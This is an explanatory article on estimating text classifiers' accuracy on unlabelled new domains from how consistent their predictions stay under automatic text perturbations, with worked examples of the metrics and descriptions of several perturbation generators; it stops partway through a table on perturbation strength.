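# Predicting the accuracy of sentiment and natural language inference classifiers on new domains from the consistency of their outputs under text perturbations

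## Judging a classifier on a new domain without labels

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and they tend to work best on texts that resemble those examples. Suppose a shop has a classifier trained on book reviews to predict how many stars each reviewer gave. The shop now wants to run it on e-mailed comments about kitchen tools, which have no star ratings to serve as labels. The shop therefore cannot check how often the classifier is right about these comments, or whether another classifier would do better.

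One way to judge a classifier without labels is to measure how consistent its answers are. A program makes slightly altered copies of each text, the classifier processes each copy, and the consistency score is how often the answer stays the same. Researchers have tested how well such scores predict accuracy on several tasks, including two text tasks, sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

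### Tasks, domains and accuracy

Sentiment analysis means predicting the opinion a text expresses, here as a rating from one to five stars. A comment such as "The peeler went blunt in a week and then the handle snapped" should be rated one star, or perhaps two.

Natural language inference (NLI) takes a pair of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, or contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, give the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The correct label is neutral, since a person can eat dairy without any great love of cheese. (One of the four people who checked this pair chose entailment.)

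Accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label is correct. For star ratings, predicting four stars for a five-star review counts as just as wrong as predicting one star. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct labels, and a small labelled sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a classifier is right about 70% of the time, an estimate from 100 labelled reviews has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 2,000 reviews.

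A domain is a source or kind of text, such as book reviews or telephone conversations. Domain shift is the difference between the domain a classifier learned from and the one where people use it. A new domain, also called out-of-distribution data, is one that the classifier did not see in training but that has the same set of labels. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, observed that people express sentiment differently in different domains, and that labelling text from every domain of interest is impractical. A reviewer may praise a book as "well-written" and a blender as "reliable", and a classifier trained on books has had little chance to learn that "reliable" is praise.

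Much of the work on this problem assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution P(X) of texts X differs between the domains but P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the text, stays the same. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2023), the central study of consistency scores on new domains, makes this assumption. The blender example is compatible with it, because "reliable" would also be praise in a book review, though it is rarer there. The assumption rules out the same text deserving different labels in different domains. If people who write "Does the job, arrived late" typically give four stars to a book and three to a peeler, the assumption fails, and no method that uses only the texts and the classifier's outputs could detect it.

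Accuracy can fall even under covariate shift. The classifier has learned to approximate the relation between text and label, and it does this best for texts that resemble many of its training texts. Most tool reviews may resemble only a few.

### Three questions about a new domain

The shop could be asking any of three things, and they are easy to confuse.

To choose the best of several classifiers for one new domain, we only need a score that ranks them correctly. The score's absolute value doesn't matter.

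The shop may need to estimate how accurate a given classifier will be on the new domain, perhaps because it has decided to read the comments by hand if the classifier is right less than 65% of the time. A ranking of classifiers doesn't provide this estimate. The shop needs a rule that converts the score into an accuracy, and the rule has to hold on the new domain.

Another task is to predict on which of several new domains a single classifier will do worst. A company that can afford to label text from only one domain would want to know this. The scores have to be comparable between kinds of text, although tool reviews and film reviews may differ in length, vocabulary, and how much an altered word matters.

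A score can succeed at one of these comparisons and fail at another, so the claim that consistency "predicts accuracy" means little unless we know which one the researchers made.

### Measuring how well a score predicts accuracy

To test a score, researchers need a new domain for which they have labels. They train a set of classifiers, called the model pool, and compute each one's score on the new domain without the labels. They then use the labels to find each classifier's true accuracy. The table shows an invented pool of five classifiers trained on book reviews and tested on tool reviews. The last two columns come from a straight line, explained below.

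| Classifier | Consistency score | True accuracy (%) | Accuracy from the line (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 65 | 64 | 1 |
| C | 0.88 | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| D | 0.92 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| E | 0.96 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well the score orders the classifiers by accuracy. The five classifiers form ten pairs, and in nine of them the classifier with the higher score is also more accurate. The exception is the pair B and C, where C has the higher score but B is more accurate. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A perfect ordering gives 1, a completely reversed one gives −1, and a score unrelated to accuracy gives about 0.

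It is tempting to read a τ of 0.8 as "right 80% of the time", but that is too low. Let C be the number of correctly ordered pairs, D the number of wrongly ordered ones and N the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, C + D = N, so τ = (C − D)/N = (2C − N)/N, and therefore

C/N = (1 + τ)/2.

For the invented pool this gives (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, which matches the nine correctly ordered pairs out of ten. For τ = 0.83, which is close to the best value that Ng and colleagues report for sentiment analysis on new domains, about 91.5% of pairs are in the right order.

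τ ignores the size of a mistake. Swapping two classifiers whose accuracies differ by a tenth of a point costs as much as swapping two that differ by ten points. Its value also depends on the pool: if some classifiers are much worse than the rest, many of the pairs are easy to order, and τ can be high even though the score does poorly among the few good classifiers that a user would seriously consider.

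The other two measures concern the accuracy itself. The line that best fits the five classifiers in the table is

accuracy = 22 + 50 × score,

with accuracy in percent. It misses the true accuracies by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 points. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these misses, 0.8 points. R², the coefficient of determination, compares the line with the crudest possible guess, which is to give every classifier the pool's average accuracy of 66%. The squared errors of the line add up to 6 and those of the crude guess to 46, so R² = 1 − 6/46, or about 0.87. An R² of 1 would mean that all the classifiers lie exactly on the line.

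An MAE is hard to judge on its own. In this pool the crude guess has an MAE of 2.8 points, so 0.8 is a real improvement. In a pool where all the accuracies lay between 65% and 67%, guessing 66% every time would give an MAE of at most 1 point.

The same invented numbers show that the three questions can have different answers. Suppose that another five classifiers, trained on clothing reviews, have the same scores on tool reviews as A to E, but each is 5 points less accurate. Their order by accuracy is the same, so τ is still 0.8, and a new line fitted to them would have the same R². The score still helps to pick out the better classifiers, but the line fitted to A to E overestimates their accuracy by 5 points on average.

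Or suppose the original five classifiers are run on pet reviews, and each scores 0.03 higher but is 4 percentage points less accurate than on tool reviews. τ is 0.8 within each domain, but anyone who used the scores to choose the domain where the classifiers are more accurate would choose pet reviews, and would be wrong for all five.

The accuracy predictions that Ng and colleagues evaluate with R² and MAE depend on labels from the new domain. To predict the accuracy of classifiers trained on books and tested on tools, for example, they fit a line to classifiers trained on the remaining domains, using those classifiers' true accuracies on tools. R² and MAE therefore measure how consistent the relation between score and accuracy is across training domains. Someone without labels from the new domain would have to get a line from elsewhere. Computing τ also requires labels, but only to check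 the order of the classifiers, not to produce it.

### The Amazon and MultiNLI domains

For sentiment analysis, Ng and colleagues use Amazon product reviews, split by product category into ten domains: books, clothing, home, Kindle, movies, pets, sports, tech, tools and toys. They train on each domain in turn and test on the other nine as new domains, which gives 90 combinations of training and test domain. The correct label is the reviewer's rating.

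For NLI they use the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI), which Williams and colleagues built to cover a wide range of written and spoken American English. It holds 433,000 sentence pairs in ten genres. To make them, the researchers took premises from existing texts and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each, one that must be true given the premise, one that must be false and one that might be either. Five genres have training data, with between 77,000 and 84,000 pairs each:

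- fiction
- government reports, speeches and letters
- articles from the magazine *Slate*
- telephone conversations
- travel guides

The other five genres have only development and test data, with 2,000 pairs of each per genre. They are the report of the 9/11 Commission, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short posts about linguistics from the magazine *Verbatim*. Ng and colleagues train each classifier on one of the five genres with training data and treat the other nine genres as new domains, which gives 45 combinations.

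The labels in MultiNLI are less certain than star ratings, which come from the reviewers themselves. For the development and test sets, four more people labelled each pair, and the majority label of the five counted as correct. Individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time.

Classifiers lose much more accuracy between some of these domains than between others. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, a paper on generating altered texts as extra training data, trained classifiers on one domain at a time and tested them on all the others. Without the extra data, a convolutional network, which classifies a text from short patterns of words, averaged 70.7% on its own Amazon category and 67.6% on the rest. On MultiNLI, the average for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, fell from 84.3% to 80.6%. These losses are modest, but the convolutional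 network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 72.1% between two sets of film reviews, one of short excerpts and the other of full-length reviews, with only two labels to choose from.

Accuracy on the main datasets typically drops by three or four points on a new domain, so an error of two points in the estimated accuracy is large relative to the drop. Averages also hide differences between individual domains. Williams and colleagues trained an NLI classifier on all five training genres together and found almost the same accuracy on those genres (72.3%) as on the five unseen ones (72.1%). But it reached only 67.9% on *Slate*, which was in its training data, and 74.7% on the fundraising letters, which were not. The newness of a domain is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will do badly on it, which is part of why comparing domains is difficult.

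### The idea of the method

The method uses the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Take the comment "The blade is sharp and the handle is easy to hold." A program applies perturbations, automatic changes meant to preserve the correct label, and produces versions such as "The blade is sharp and the grip is easy to hold." The classifier predicts a rating for the original and for every altered version. If it gives five stars to four versions out of five and four stars to the other, its agreement on this comment is 0.8. The average over all the comments is the consistency score. Ng and colleagues use a form of this score that they call neighborhood invariance. Calculating it requires the texts, a way of altering them, and the classifier's predictions, but not the training data or the classifier's internals, so the method also works on a classifier that someone else runs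 as a service.

One condition for the score to be informative is that the perturbations preserve the label. If a program turns "sharp" into "blunt", a good classifier ought to change its answer, but doing so would lower its score. This is a greater risk for NLI than for sentiment analysis, because changing a single word can turn an entailment into a contradiction, while most reviews contain several signs of the writer's opinion.

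The classifier's stability must also correlate with its correctness, which the calculation doesn't guarantee. A classifier that gives five stars to every text has a perfect consistency score of 1, but its accuracy is just the share of reviews that have five stars. Ng and colleagues argue that the link should hold in less extreme cases, because a classifier whose answers stay constant across variations of each text is in effect simpler, and simpler classifiers should generalize better to new data. They present this as an intuition, not a proof, and support it with the correlations they measured.

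## Computing the consistency score

Computing neighborhood invariance, the form of the consistency score that Ng and colleagues use, takes five steps:

1. Take one text and make N − 1 perturbed versions of it. Together with the original, that makes N versions.
2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Find the label that the classifier predicts most often.
4. Record the share of the N versions that have this label.
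5. Do the same for every other text, and average the shares.

In the main experiments, N is 11, counting the original and ten perturbed versions. For natural language inference, each version is a pair of sentences. If two labels tie for first place in step 3, we can pick either, because both have the same share.

### The formula and an example

Let f(x) be the label that classifier f predicts for text x, out of k possible labels. The neighborhood of x, written G(x), is the set of all texts that the perturbations can turn x into, up to some chosen strength, such as a maximum percentage of altered words. For each label j, Ng and colleagues define p_j(x) as the share of the neighborhood to which the classifier gives that label:

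p_j(x) = (number of texts x′ in G(x) with f(x′) = j) / (number of texts in G(x)).

Neighborhood invariance, written μ (mu), is the largest of these shares:

μ(f, x) = max_j p_j(x).

Computing μ exactly is infeasible for ordinary texts because their neighborhoods are too large. A ten-word sentence with five acceptable substitutes for each word has a neighborhood of 6¹⁰ texts, or about 60 million. The five steps above therefore estimate μ from a random sample of N versions that always includes the original. This estimate differs slightly from the definition because versions that the program produces more often have more weight.

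Suppose the classifier predicts four stars for 8 of the 11 versions of the review "Sturdy little peeler, though the handle gets slippery when wet," three stars for 2 and five stars for 1. The shares are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so μ = 8/11, or about 0.73. If the dataset had only two other reviews, one with the same prediction for all 11 versions and one with a majority of 6, the dataset's score would be (8/11 + 11/11 + 6/11)/3, or about 0.76.

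The score μ can be at most 1, and its minimum is 1/k if N is large and slightly more if it isn't. Among 11 star ratings, one value must occur at least three times, so μ can't fall below 3/11 (0.27). With the three labels of natural language inference, the minimum is 4/11 (0.36).

Like accuracy, the score ignores how far apart two labels are. Eight predictions of four stars and three of five stars give the same μ as eight of four stars and three of one star, although the second classifier is much more erratic.

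### The majority label and the original prediction

Suppose the classifier in the example gives the original review three stars, making it one of the two three-star versions. Only 1 of the 10 perturbed versions then agrees with the original, so a score that counts agreement with the original prediction would be 0.1, while μ is still 0.73. If the original is instead one of the eight four-star versions, 7 of the 10 perturbed versions agree with it, and that score would be 0.7, close to μ.

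Ng and colleagues compare the outputs with the majority answer because they don't want to assume that the classifier's answer on the original text is correct. Their score treats the original as one of eleven versions. This makes sense for describing how the classifier behaves around a text, but accuracy depends only on the predictions for the originals. Suppose the perturbations preserve the label, and the classifier gives three stars to the original and four to most of the other versions. Then either its answer on the original is wrong or most of the other answers are. An agreement of 0.1 with the original answer marks the prediction for this review as doubtful, whereas a μ of 0.73 does not distinguish it from a review where the original is in the majority.

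The choice has less effect on the average for a dataset, because the two counts differ much only for texts whose original prediction is in the minority. With N = 2 it has no effect at all on the ranking of classifiers. The single perturbed version either agrees with the original, which gives μ = 1, or disagrees, which gives μ = 1/2. If A is the share of texts on which they agree, the average is

A × 1 + (1 − A) × 1/2 = (1 + A)/2.

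Whichever classifier has the higher A also has the higher average μ.

### Using all the shares

μ depends on the largest share alone. As an alternative, Ng and colleagues tried the negative entropy of the shares,

Σ_j p_j(x) log p_j(x),

where labels that never occur contribute nothing. The result is 0 if all versions have the same label and becomes more negative as the predictions spread over more labels. With natural logarithms, the peeler review has a negative entropy of about −0.76. Had the three dissenting versions all received the same label, the value would be −0.59, and had they received three different labels, −0.89, while μ would be 0.73 in every case.

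The extra detail in negative entropy brings no clear benefit over μ. Ng and colleagues describe its results as similar or slightly worse on most measures, but their figures for the convolutional networks are more mixed. On Amazon reviews, negative entropy ranked these classifiers slightly better for all four kinds of perturbation. With altered texts from SSMBA, for example, the average τ rose from 0.677 to 0.708. However, the mean absolute error of the accuracy predictions grew from 1.93 to 2.53 points. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, τ was almost identical, at 0.832 with μ and 0.830 with negative entropy. Someone who only wants to rank small classifiers might try both, but μ is easier to interpret and performs nearly as well.

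### Adding the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to every label and predict the label with the highest probability, which is called the classifier's confidence. A prediction that stays the same with a confidence of 0.95 seems more stable than one that does so with a confidence of 0.40. Two scores developed for image classifiers take this into account.

Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, altered training images and added up penalties for the resulting changes in a network's output. The penalty is the change in confidence if the network still predicts the same class, and otherwise a fixed number that they set by hand for each alteration. They reasoned that networks recognize images mainly by texture, so they set a higher penalty when an alteration preserves it. A changed prediction gets a penalty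 of 6 after mirroring, which leaves the texture intact, but only 2 or 3 after a filter that removes most of the texture and leaves only the outlines.

Their method was first runner-up in a competition to predict how well image classifiers generalize to unseen images from the same source as the training images. The hand-set penalties noticeably affected its score. Three submissions with different settings scored between 33.7 and 41.8 on the competition's public set of classifiers, where higher is better.

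Ng and colleagues object that such a score is brittle because it needs manual tuning, takes the network's own prediction as the truth, and uses training images. The use of training images is the most serious problem for a new domain. A network that has learned its training examples almost perfectly may be very stable on them and much less stable on anything else, and a score computed only on book reviews will be the same whether the classifier is then used on tool reviews or film reviews. But this limitation comes from Aithal and colleagues' choice to compute the score on training images. Agreement with the original prediction requires no labels, so anyone can measure it on texts or images from a new domain.

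Deng, Gould and Zheng did so with images. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, introduced effective invariance, which combines agreement and confidence without any weights to tune. Let c be the confidence of the prediction for the original and c′ the confidence of the prediction for the altered version. Then

effective invariance = √(c × c′) if the two predicted labels are the same, and 0 otherwise.

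If a classifier predicts four stars for both the original and altered versions of a review, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the value is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If both confidences are 0.9, the value is 0.9. If the labels differ, the value is 0, however close the probabilities are. When there are several altered versions, Deng and colleagues average the values over the dataset for each alteration, then average the results.

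Deng and colleagues show that measuring how much the whole list of probabilities changes can mislead. If a classifier gives almost equal probabilities to all labels, a tiny change can put another label on top, but the distance between the two lists would still be small. This matters most on difficult data, where such flat outputs are common. Across 150 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one standard distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) had a linear correlation with accuracy of −0.86 on ordinary test photographs, but only −0.17 on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The sign is negative because a larger distance means less stability. Effective invariance had a correlation of 0.93 on both.

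It is less clear that adding confidence to the score improves on plain agreement. In their *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance*, Deng, Gould and Zheng compared three scores on rotated images. One is plain agreement with the original prediction. Another subtracts the change in confidence from 1 when the labels agree, which is close to the score of Aithal and colleagues without its hand-set penalties. The table gives Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ but usually takes larger values.

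| Test images | Plain agreement | Agreement and change in confidence | Effective invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.927 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.846 |
| Sketches | 0.801 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Photographs chosen because a network misclassified them | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.778 |

Effective invariance ranks the classifiers much better on sketches and slightly better on the misclassified photographs, but worse on the artistic renditions and on ordinary photographs. By linear correlation, it does better on all three kinds of unusual image. It also did clearly better on smaller images, with a ρ of 0.905 against 0.637 for plain agreement on the most distant test set. The advantage therefore depends on the data, and Deng and colleagues tested no text classifiers. Effective invariance also requires confidences, which a classifier hosted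 by someone else may not return. Plain agreement and μ need only the predicted labels.

### How many versions per text

A small N inflates the score. Consider a classifier that picks one of three labels at random for every version, with equal probability. With infinitely many versions each label would have a share of 1/3, so μ would be 1/3. With N = 2, the two answers agree with probability 1/3, which gives μ = 1, and disagree with probability 2/3, which gives μ = 1/2. The expected value is

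1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The inflation arises because we choose the majority label after seeing the answers, and in a small sample some label is always ahead by luck. It fades slowly as N grows, as the expected scores of a classifier that answers at random show:

| Versions (N) | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.20 |

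With 11 versions, pure guessing on natural language inference would produce an average of 0.48, so that score does not indicate moderate consistency. The inflation also varies between texts. If a text's versions split equally between two labels, its true μ is 0.5, but two random versions give 0.75 on average, while a text whose versions all have the same label scores 1 for any N. A small N therefore compresses the scores toward the upper end, so a line that converts scores into accuracies is valid only for the N used to fit it.

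When ranking classifiers, inflation matters only if it changes their order. Ng and colleagues tested this on reviews of toys, using convolutional networks trained on the other nine Amazon categories. They varied N from 2 to 100 and calculated τ between score and accuracy. τ rose slightly with N, but the difference between 2 and 100 versions was small for each of the three kinds of perturbation tested. The supplementary document contains a similar result for images, where more rotations raised Spearman's ρ for effective invariance from 0.927 to 0.948 on ordinary photographs and from 0.846 to 0.874 on artistic renditions.

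With N = 2, ranking by μ is exactly the same as ranking by agreement with the original prediction, as shown above. Using more versions improved the ranking only slightly, so measuring agreement with the majority can't have been much better on the toy reviews than the simplest form of agreement with the original. Ng and colleagues ran this test on only one product category and one type of network, because repeating all their experiments would have taken too many resources. It is unclear whether two versions are also enough for RoBERTa or for natural language inference.

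### How many texts

The number of texts had a much larger effect. Ng and colleagues started with 2,000 toy reviews and drew smaller and smaller random subsets, down to 10 reviews. The correlation fell as the subsets shrank, because the scores became noisier.

An invented example shows why texts matter more than versions. Suppose that for four texts in five, a classifier repeats its original prediction on 95% of the perturbed versions, and for the fifth text on only 45%. Its true rate of agreement with the original is then 85%. Let n be the number of perturbed versions per text and m the number of texts. The variance of the measured rate is

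(B + W/n)/m,

where B is the variance of agreement between texts (0.04 here) and W is the average variance between versions of the same text (0.0875). More versions shrink only the second term, but more texts shrink both. With 2,000 texts, the standard error is 0.80 percentage points for one perturbed version per text, 0.49 points for ten, and 0.45 points for 99. With ten texts and ten versions of each, it is 7 points.

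Part of this error cancels out when we score several classifiers on the same texts, because a text that is unstable for one classifier is often unstable for others too. An error of several points would still hide the differences between classifiers of similar quality. A shop with ten customer comments can't use the score to choose between such classifiers, however many versions of each comment it makes.

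### The cost

Each version of each text takes one call to the classifier, so scoring M classifiers takes

M × m × N calls.

Scoring one classifier on the 2,000 toy reviews, with 11 versions of each, takes 22,000 calls, eleven times as many as labelling the reviews alone. Ng and colleagues trained 2,418 convolutional networks on Amazon reviews. Scoring all of them on toys takes about 53 million calls for each kind of perturbation, which is practical only because the networks are small. Setting N = 2 would reduce the total to fewer than 10 million.

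The perturbed versions don't depend on the classifier, so a user can generate the m × (N − 1) new texts once and reuse them for the whole pool. This also makes the comparison fairer, since every classifier processes the same perturbed texts.

If unlabelled texts are plentiful, it is better to use the calls for more texts than for more perturbed versions of each text. In the invented example, 22,000 calls give a standard error of 0.49 points with 2,000 texts and ten perturbed versions each, but 0.34 points with 11,000 texts and one perturbed version each. If the shop has only 2,000 comments, extra versions are the only way to use the remaining calls, and they still help a little.

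### Why consistency might predict accuracy

Ng and colleagues expect consistent classifiers to do better on new data because these classifiers are simpler. Their argument draws on theoretical work about classifiers whose output stays the same under certain transformations. Such a classifier in effect uses only the part of its input that the transformations leave unchanged, so it has fewer input dimensions and a simpler relation to learn.

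Suppose three features describe every review: the opinion, the word choice, and the sentence order. If each feature can take ten values, there are 1,000 combinations. A classifier that responds to all three features has to learn the right rating for each combination, and 5,000 training reviews provide an average of only five examples per combination. A classifier that ignores sentence order has only 100 combinations to learn, with an average of 50 examples of each. It is also better prepared for a new domain where people order their sentences differently. A classifier with a low consistency score gives different answers to texts that differ only in such details, so it must be using features that don't matter for the label.

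Ng and colleagues don't derive a bound on the error from μ, and proving their intuition would take several more steps. The score is an average over a sample of perturbations, and a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that the classifier has removed any dimension completely. Many known results on complexity and generalization assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, which isn't the case in a new domain. A proof would also have to exclude classifiers that always give the same answer.

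The definition does set an upper limit on accuracy if the perturbations preserve the label. All versions of a text then have the same correct label y, and the share that the classifier gets right, p_y(x), can't be larger than the largest share for any label, μ(f, x). Averaged over the dataset, accuracy on the original and perturbed texts combined is therefore at most the consistency score. For example, a classifier with a score of 0.70 must be wrong on at least 30% of the versions. Accuracy on the originals alone could be somewhat higher than the score, especially if the perturbed texts are harder to classify.

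This gives only an upper bound on accuracy. A classifier with a score of 0.95 could have any accuracy from 0 to 95%, and most of the classifiers users would want to compare have high scores. The more consistent of two such classifiers may not be the more accurate. That depends on how they make their mistakes, which researchers can find out only by testing them on labelled data.

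## Generating the perturbed texts

The consistency score depends on how a program alters the texts. Ng and colleagues use four such programs, called generators. EDA edits single words. SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps. Backtranslation translates a text into another language and back. Random replacement replaces some tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, with random ones.

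The examples below show what each generator does to two texts. The first is the review "Sturdy little peeler, though the handle gets slippery when wet." The second is an NLI pair whose premise, "The museum opens at nine and closes early on Sundays," entails the hypothesis, "The museum is open on Sundays." The altered versions are invented, but each follows its generator's rules. To keep the examples short, only the premise changes in the NLI pair.

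### EDA

EDA stands for "easy data augmentation". Data augmentation means adding altered copies of labelled texts to a training set, and this is the purpose for which Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, designed the method. For each new version, the program picks one of four operations at random:

- Synonym replacement: pick n words and replace each with a random synonym from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Very common words such as "the" and "of", known as stop words, are exempt.
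- Random insertion: take a random synonym of a random word and insert it anywhere in the sentence. Do this n times, again ignoring stop words.
- Random swap: exchange the positions of two random words, n times.
- Random deletion: delete each word with probability p.

The number of changes grows with the length of the sentence, because a long sentence can absorb more of them before its meaning is lost. For a sentence of l words,

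n = α × l,

where α (alpha) is roughly the share of words to change. For deletion, p = α. With α = 0.1, each of our ten-word sentences gets one change, or one on average in the case of deletion.

| Operation | Review | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Sturdy little peeler, though the grip gets slippery when wet. | The museum opens at nine and shut early on Sundays. |
| Random insertion | Sturdy little slippy peeler, though the handle gets slippery when wet. | The shut museum opens at nine and closes early on Sundays. |
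| Random swap | Sturdy little handle, though the peeler gets slippery when wet. | The museum closes at nine and opens early on Sundays. |
| Random deletion | Little peeler, though the handle gets slippery when wet. | The museum opens at nine and closes on Sundays. |

EDA doesn't check that its output is grammatical or makes sense. In one of Wei and Zou's examples, "the back roads of life" becomes "the backward road of life". Clumsy wording does little harm if the opinion is still clear, but deleting "Sturdy" removes the only praise in the review, and deleting "early" turns the entailment into a contradiction.

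Deletion can also leave the text unchanged. The chance that all ten words remain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An unchanged copy always gets the same prediction as the original, so it raises the consistency score without testing the classifier.

In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) object to deleting words because it loses information. Their variant inserts punctuation marks at random and keeps every word in its original order. As extra training data, the resulting texts gave better results than EDA on all five datasets they tried. For a consistency score, though, the added punctuation may change most classifiers' outputs too little to tell the classifiers apart.

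### SSMBA

SSMBA stands for "self-supervised manifold based data augmentation". In their 2020 paper on the method, Ng and colleagues assume that natural texts occupy only a small region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible sequences of words. Most random edits lead out of this region and produce something nobody would write. SSMBA therefore damages a text and then repairs it, so that the result is a different text that should again look natural:

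1. Select a certain share of the tokens at random.
2. Mask 80% of the selected tokens, which means hiding them behind a placeholder. Replace another 10% with random tokens, and leave the last 10% as they are.
3. Run a masked language model such as BERT or RoBERTa on the damaged text. These models learned in training to restore missing tokens from the words on both sides, and they assign a probability to every possible token at each selected position.
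4. Draw a new token for each selected position according to these probabilities.

At a strength of 15%, the program would select one or two tokens in a ten-word sentence. If it masks "handle" and "slippery", the language model fills the blanks in "Sturdy little peeler, though the ___ gets ___ when wet." It might produce "Sturdy little peeler, though the blade gets rusty when wet," which is fluent and deserves about the same rating. In the premise, masking "Sundays" might produce "The museum opens at nine and closes early on Fridays." This is just as fluent, but it no longer settles whether the museum is open on Sundays, so the correct label becomes neutral.

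The strength of SSMBA is measured by how many tokens are selected. Often fewer tokens change, because the language model restores the original word, especially where the context allows few alternatives, as in "when ___ comes to shove". The model also makes a new prediction for selected tokens that were not masked, so it can change those too.

The user can restrict the draw in step 4 to the most probable tokens. The example command that Ng and colleagues publish with their code selects a quarter of the tokens, makes eight versions of each text and draws from the ten most probable tokens at each position. In the 2020 experiments, drawing from all tokens gave the most useful training data. The size of the language model had little effect. Accuracy on new domains rose by 0.73 percentage points with a model of 82 million parameters and by 0.78 points with models of 125 and 355 million.

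A masked language model fills gaps with words that were likely in its training data, which can pull a specialized text toward ordinary prose. This may have happened in one of the 2020 experiments, where Ng and colleagues used SSMBA to add training data for a system that translates German medical texts, whose language differs a lot from what the masked model had learned. Translation quality within the medical domain fell from 57.0 to 54.9 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When the texts to be classified use unusual language, such as clinical notes or a shop's part numbers, it is worth reading a few dozen perturbed texts before trusting the score.

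### Backtranslation

Backtranslation uses two translation systems, one from English into another language and one back into English. Xie, Dai and colleagues used French as the other language in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019). The peeler review might become "Petit éplucheur solide, même si le manche devient glissant lorsqu'il est mouillé" and return as "Solid little peeler, even if the handle becomes slippery when it's wet." The museum premise might return as "The museum opens at 9 a.m. and closes early on Sunday."

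A translation system normally searches for the most probable translation, so it would return the same sentence every time. To get varied paraphrases, Xie and colleagues draw the words at random instead and control the amount of randomness with a temperature T. If the system gives candidate token i the probability p_i, the program draws it with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches 0, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 1. Suppose the system gives "slippery" a probability of 0.7, "slick" 0.2 and "greasy" 0.1. At T = 0.7, these become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, so the less likely words are picked less often but still appear sometimes.

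Backtranslation can change the structure of a sentence. EDA can do this only by breaking the structure, and SSMBA only within a fixed number of token positions. Xie and colleagues find that backtranslation preserves the overall meaning well but gives little control over which words are kept. For classifying texts by topic, where a few keywords determine the label, they use another method that replaces only uninformative words.

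### Random replacement

Random replacement swaps a share of the tokens for random ones, without following any linguistic rule. The peeler review might become "Sturdy little peeler, though the parliament gets slippery when wet," and the premise might become "The museum opens at nine and closes orbit on Sundays." The classifiers of Ng and colleagues use a vocabulary of 50,263 tokens, so a randomly chosen token will almost never fit the context and will often be only a fragment of a word.

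This makes random replacement a useful baseline. If it predicted accuracy as well as SSMBA does, there would be no reason to run a language model to produce natural sentences. Xie and colleagues' theory of training for consistency assumes that an altered text could occur in the domain. SSMBA, backtranslation and most of EDA's synonym replacements come much closer to meeting that assumption than random replacement does.

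### Paraphrases by large language models

A large language model can paraphrase a whole text directly, without translating it into French and back. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) survey research from 2019 to 2025 and describe paraphrasing an existing dataset, with software or human writers, as a common way to test consistency. More than two thirds of the studies they examined test models that generate text. They criticize the field for neglecting models such as RoBERTa, which process text but don't generate it, and standard tasks such as predicting sentiment. Ng and colleagues didn't include paraphrasing by a large language model among their four generators either, so the main argument for using it in a consistency score is that it resembles backtranslation.

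An instruction for reviews could be: "Rewrite this review in different words. Keep each opinion exactly as strong as it is, and add nothing." For a premise, it would be sensible to also require that times, numbers, negations and words such as "all" or "only" keep their meaning. The request should not include the classifier's prediction, because the model might then write a version that fits the prediction better than the original did.

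The user can ask for a few changed words or a complete rewrite, and can adjust the temperature, but no setting fixes the share of tokens that will change at, say, 15%. One remedy is to count the changed words afterwards and discard versions outside a chosen range. The versions may also be too similar, since ten separate requests at a low temperature may return almost the same sentence ten times. Asking for ten different versions in a single request should help. Fluency is less likely to be a problem, but a rewrite may turn a hasty comment or a transcribed telephone call into tidy written English and remove the features that made the domain new.

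Novikova and colleagues also warn about tests that sample several answers to the same unperturbed text. In these tests, a high temperature in the model being tested can exaggerate its inconsistency, because it makes the model output words it would not normally use. A high temperature in the paraphrasing program only makes the texts more varied.

### Choosing the strength

Ng and colleagues set a maximum strength for each generator and used it for both sentiment analysis and NLI. The last two columns of the table show these settings applied to inputs of average length, which is 67 tokens for an Amazon review and 36 for a MultiNLI pair (Ng et al., 2020).

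| Generator | Maximum strength | Tokens in a review | Tokens in an NLI pair |
|---|---|---|---|
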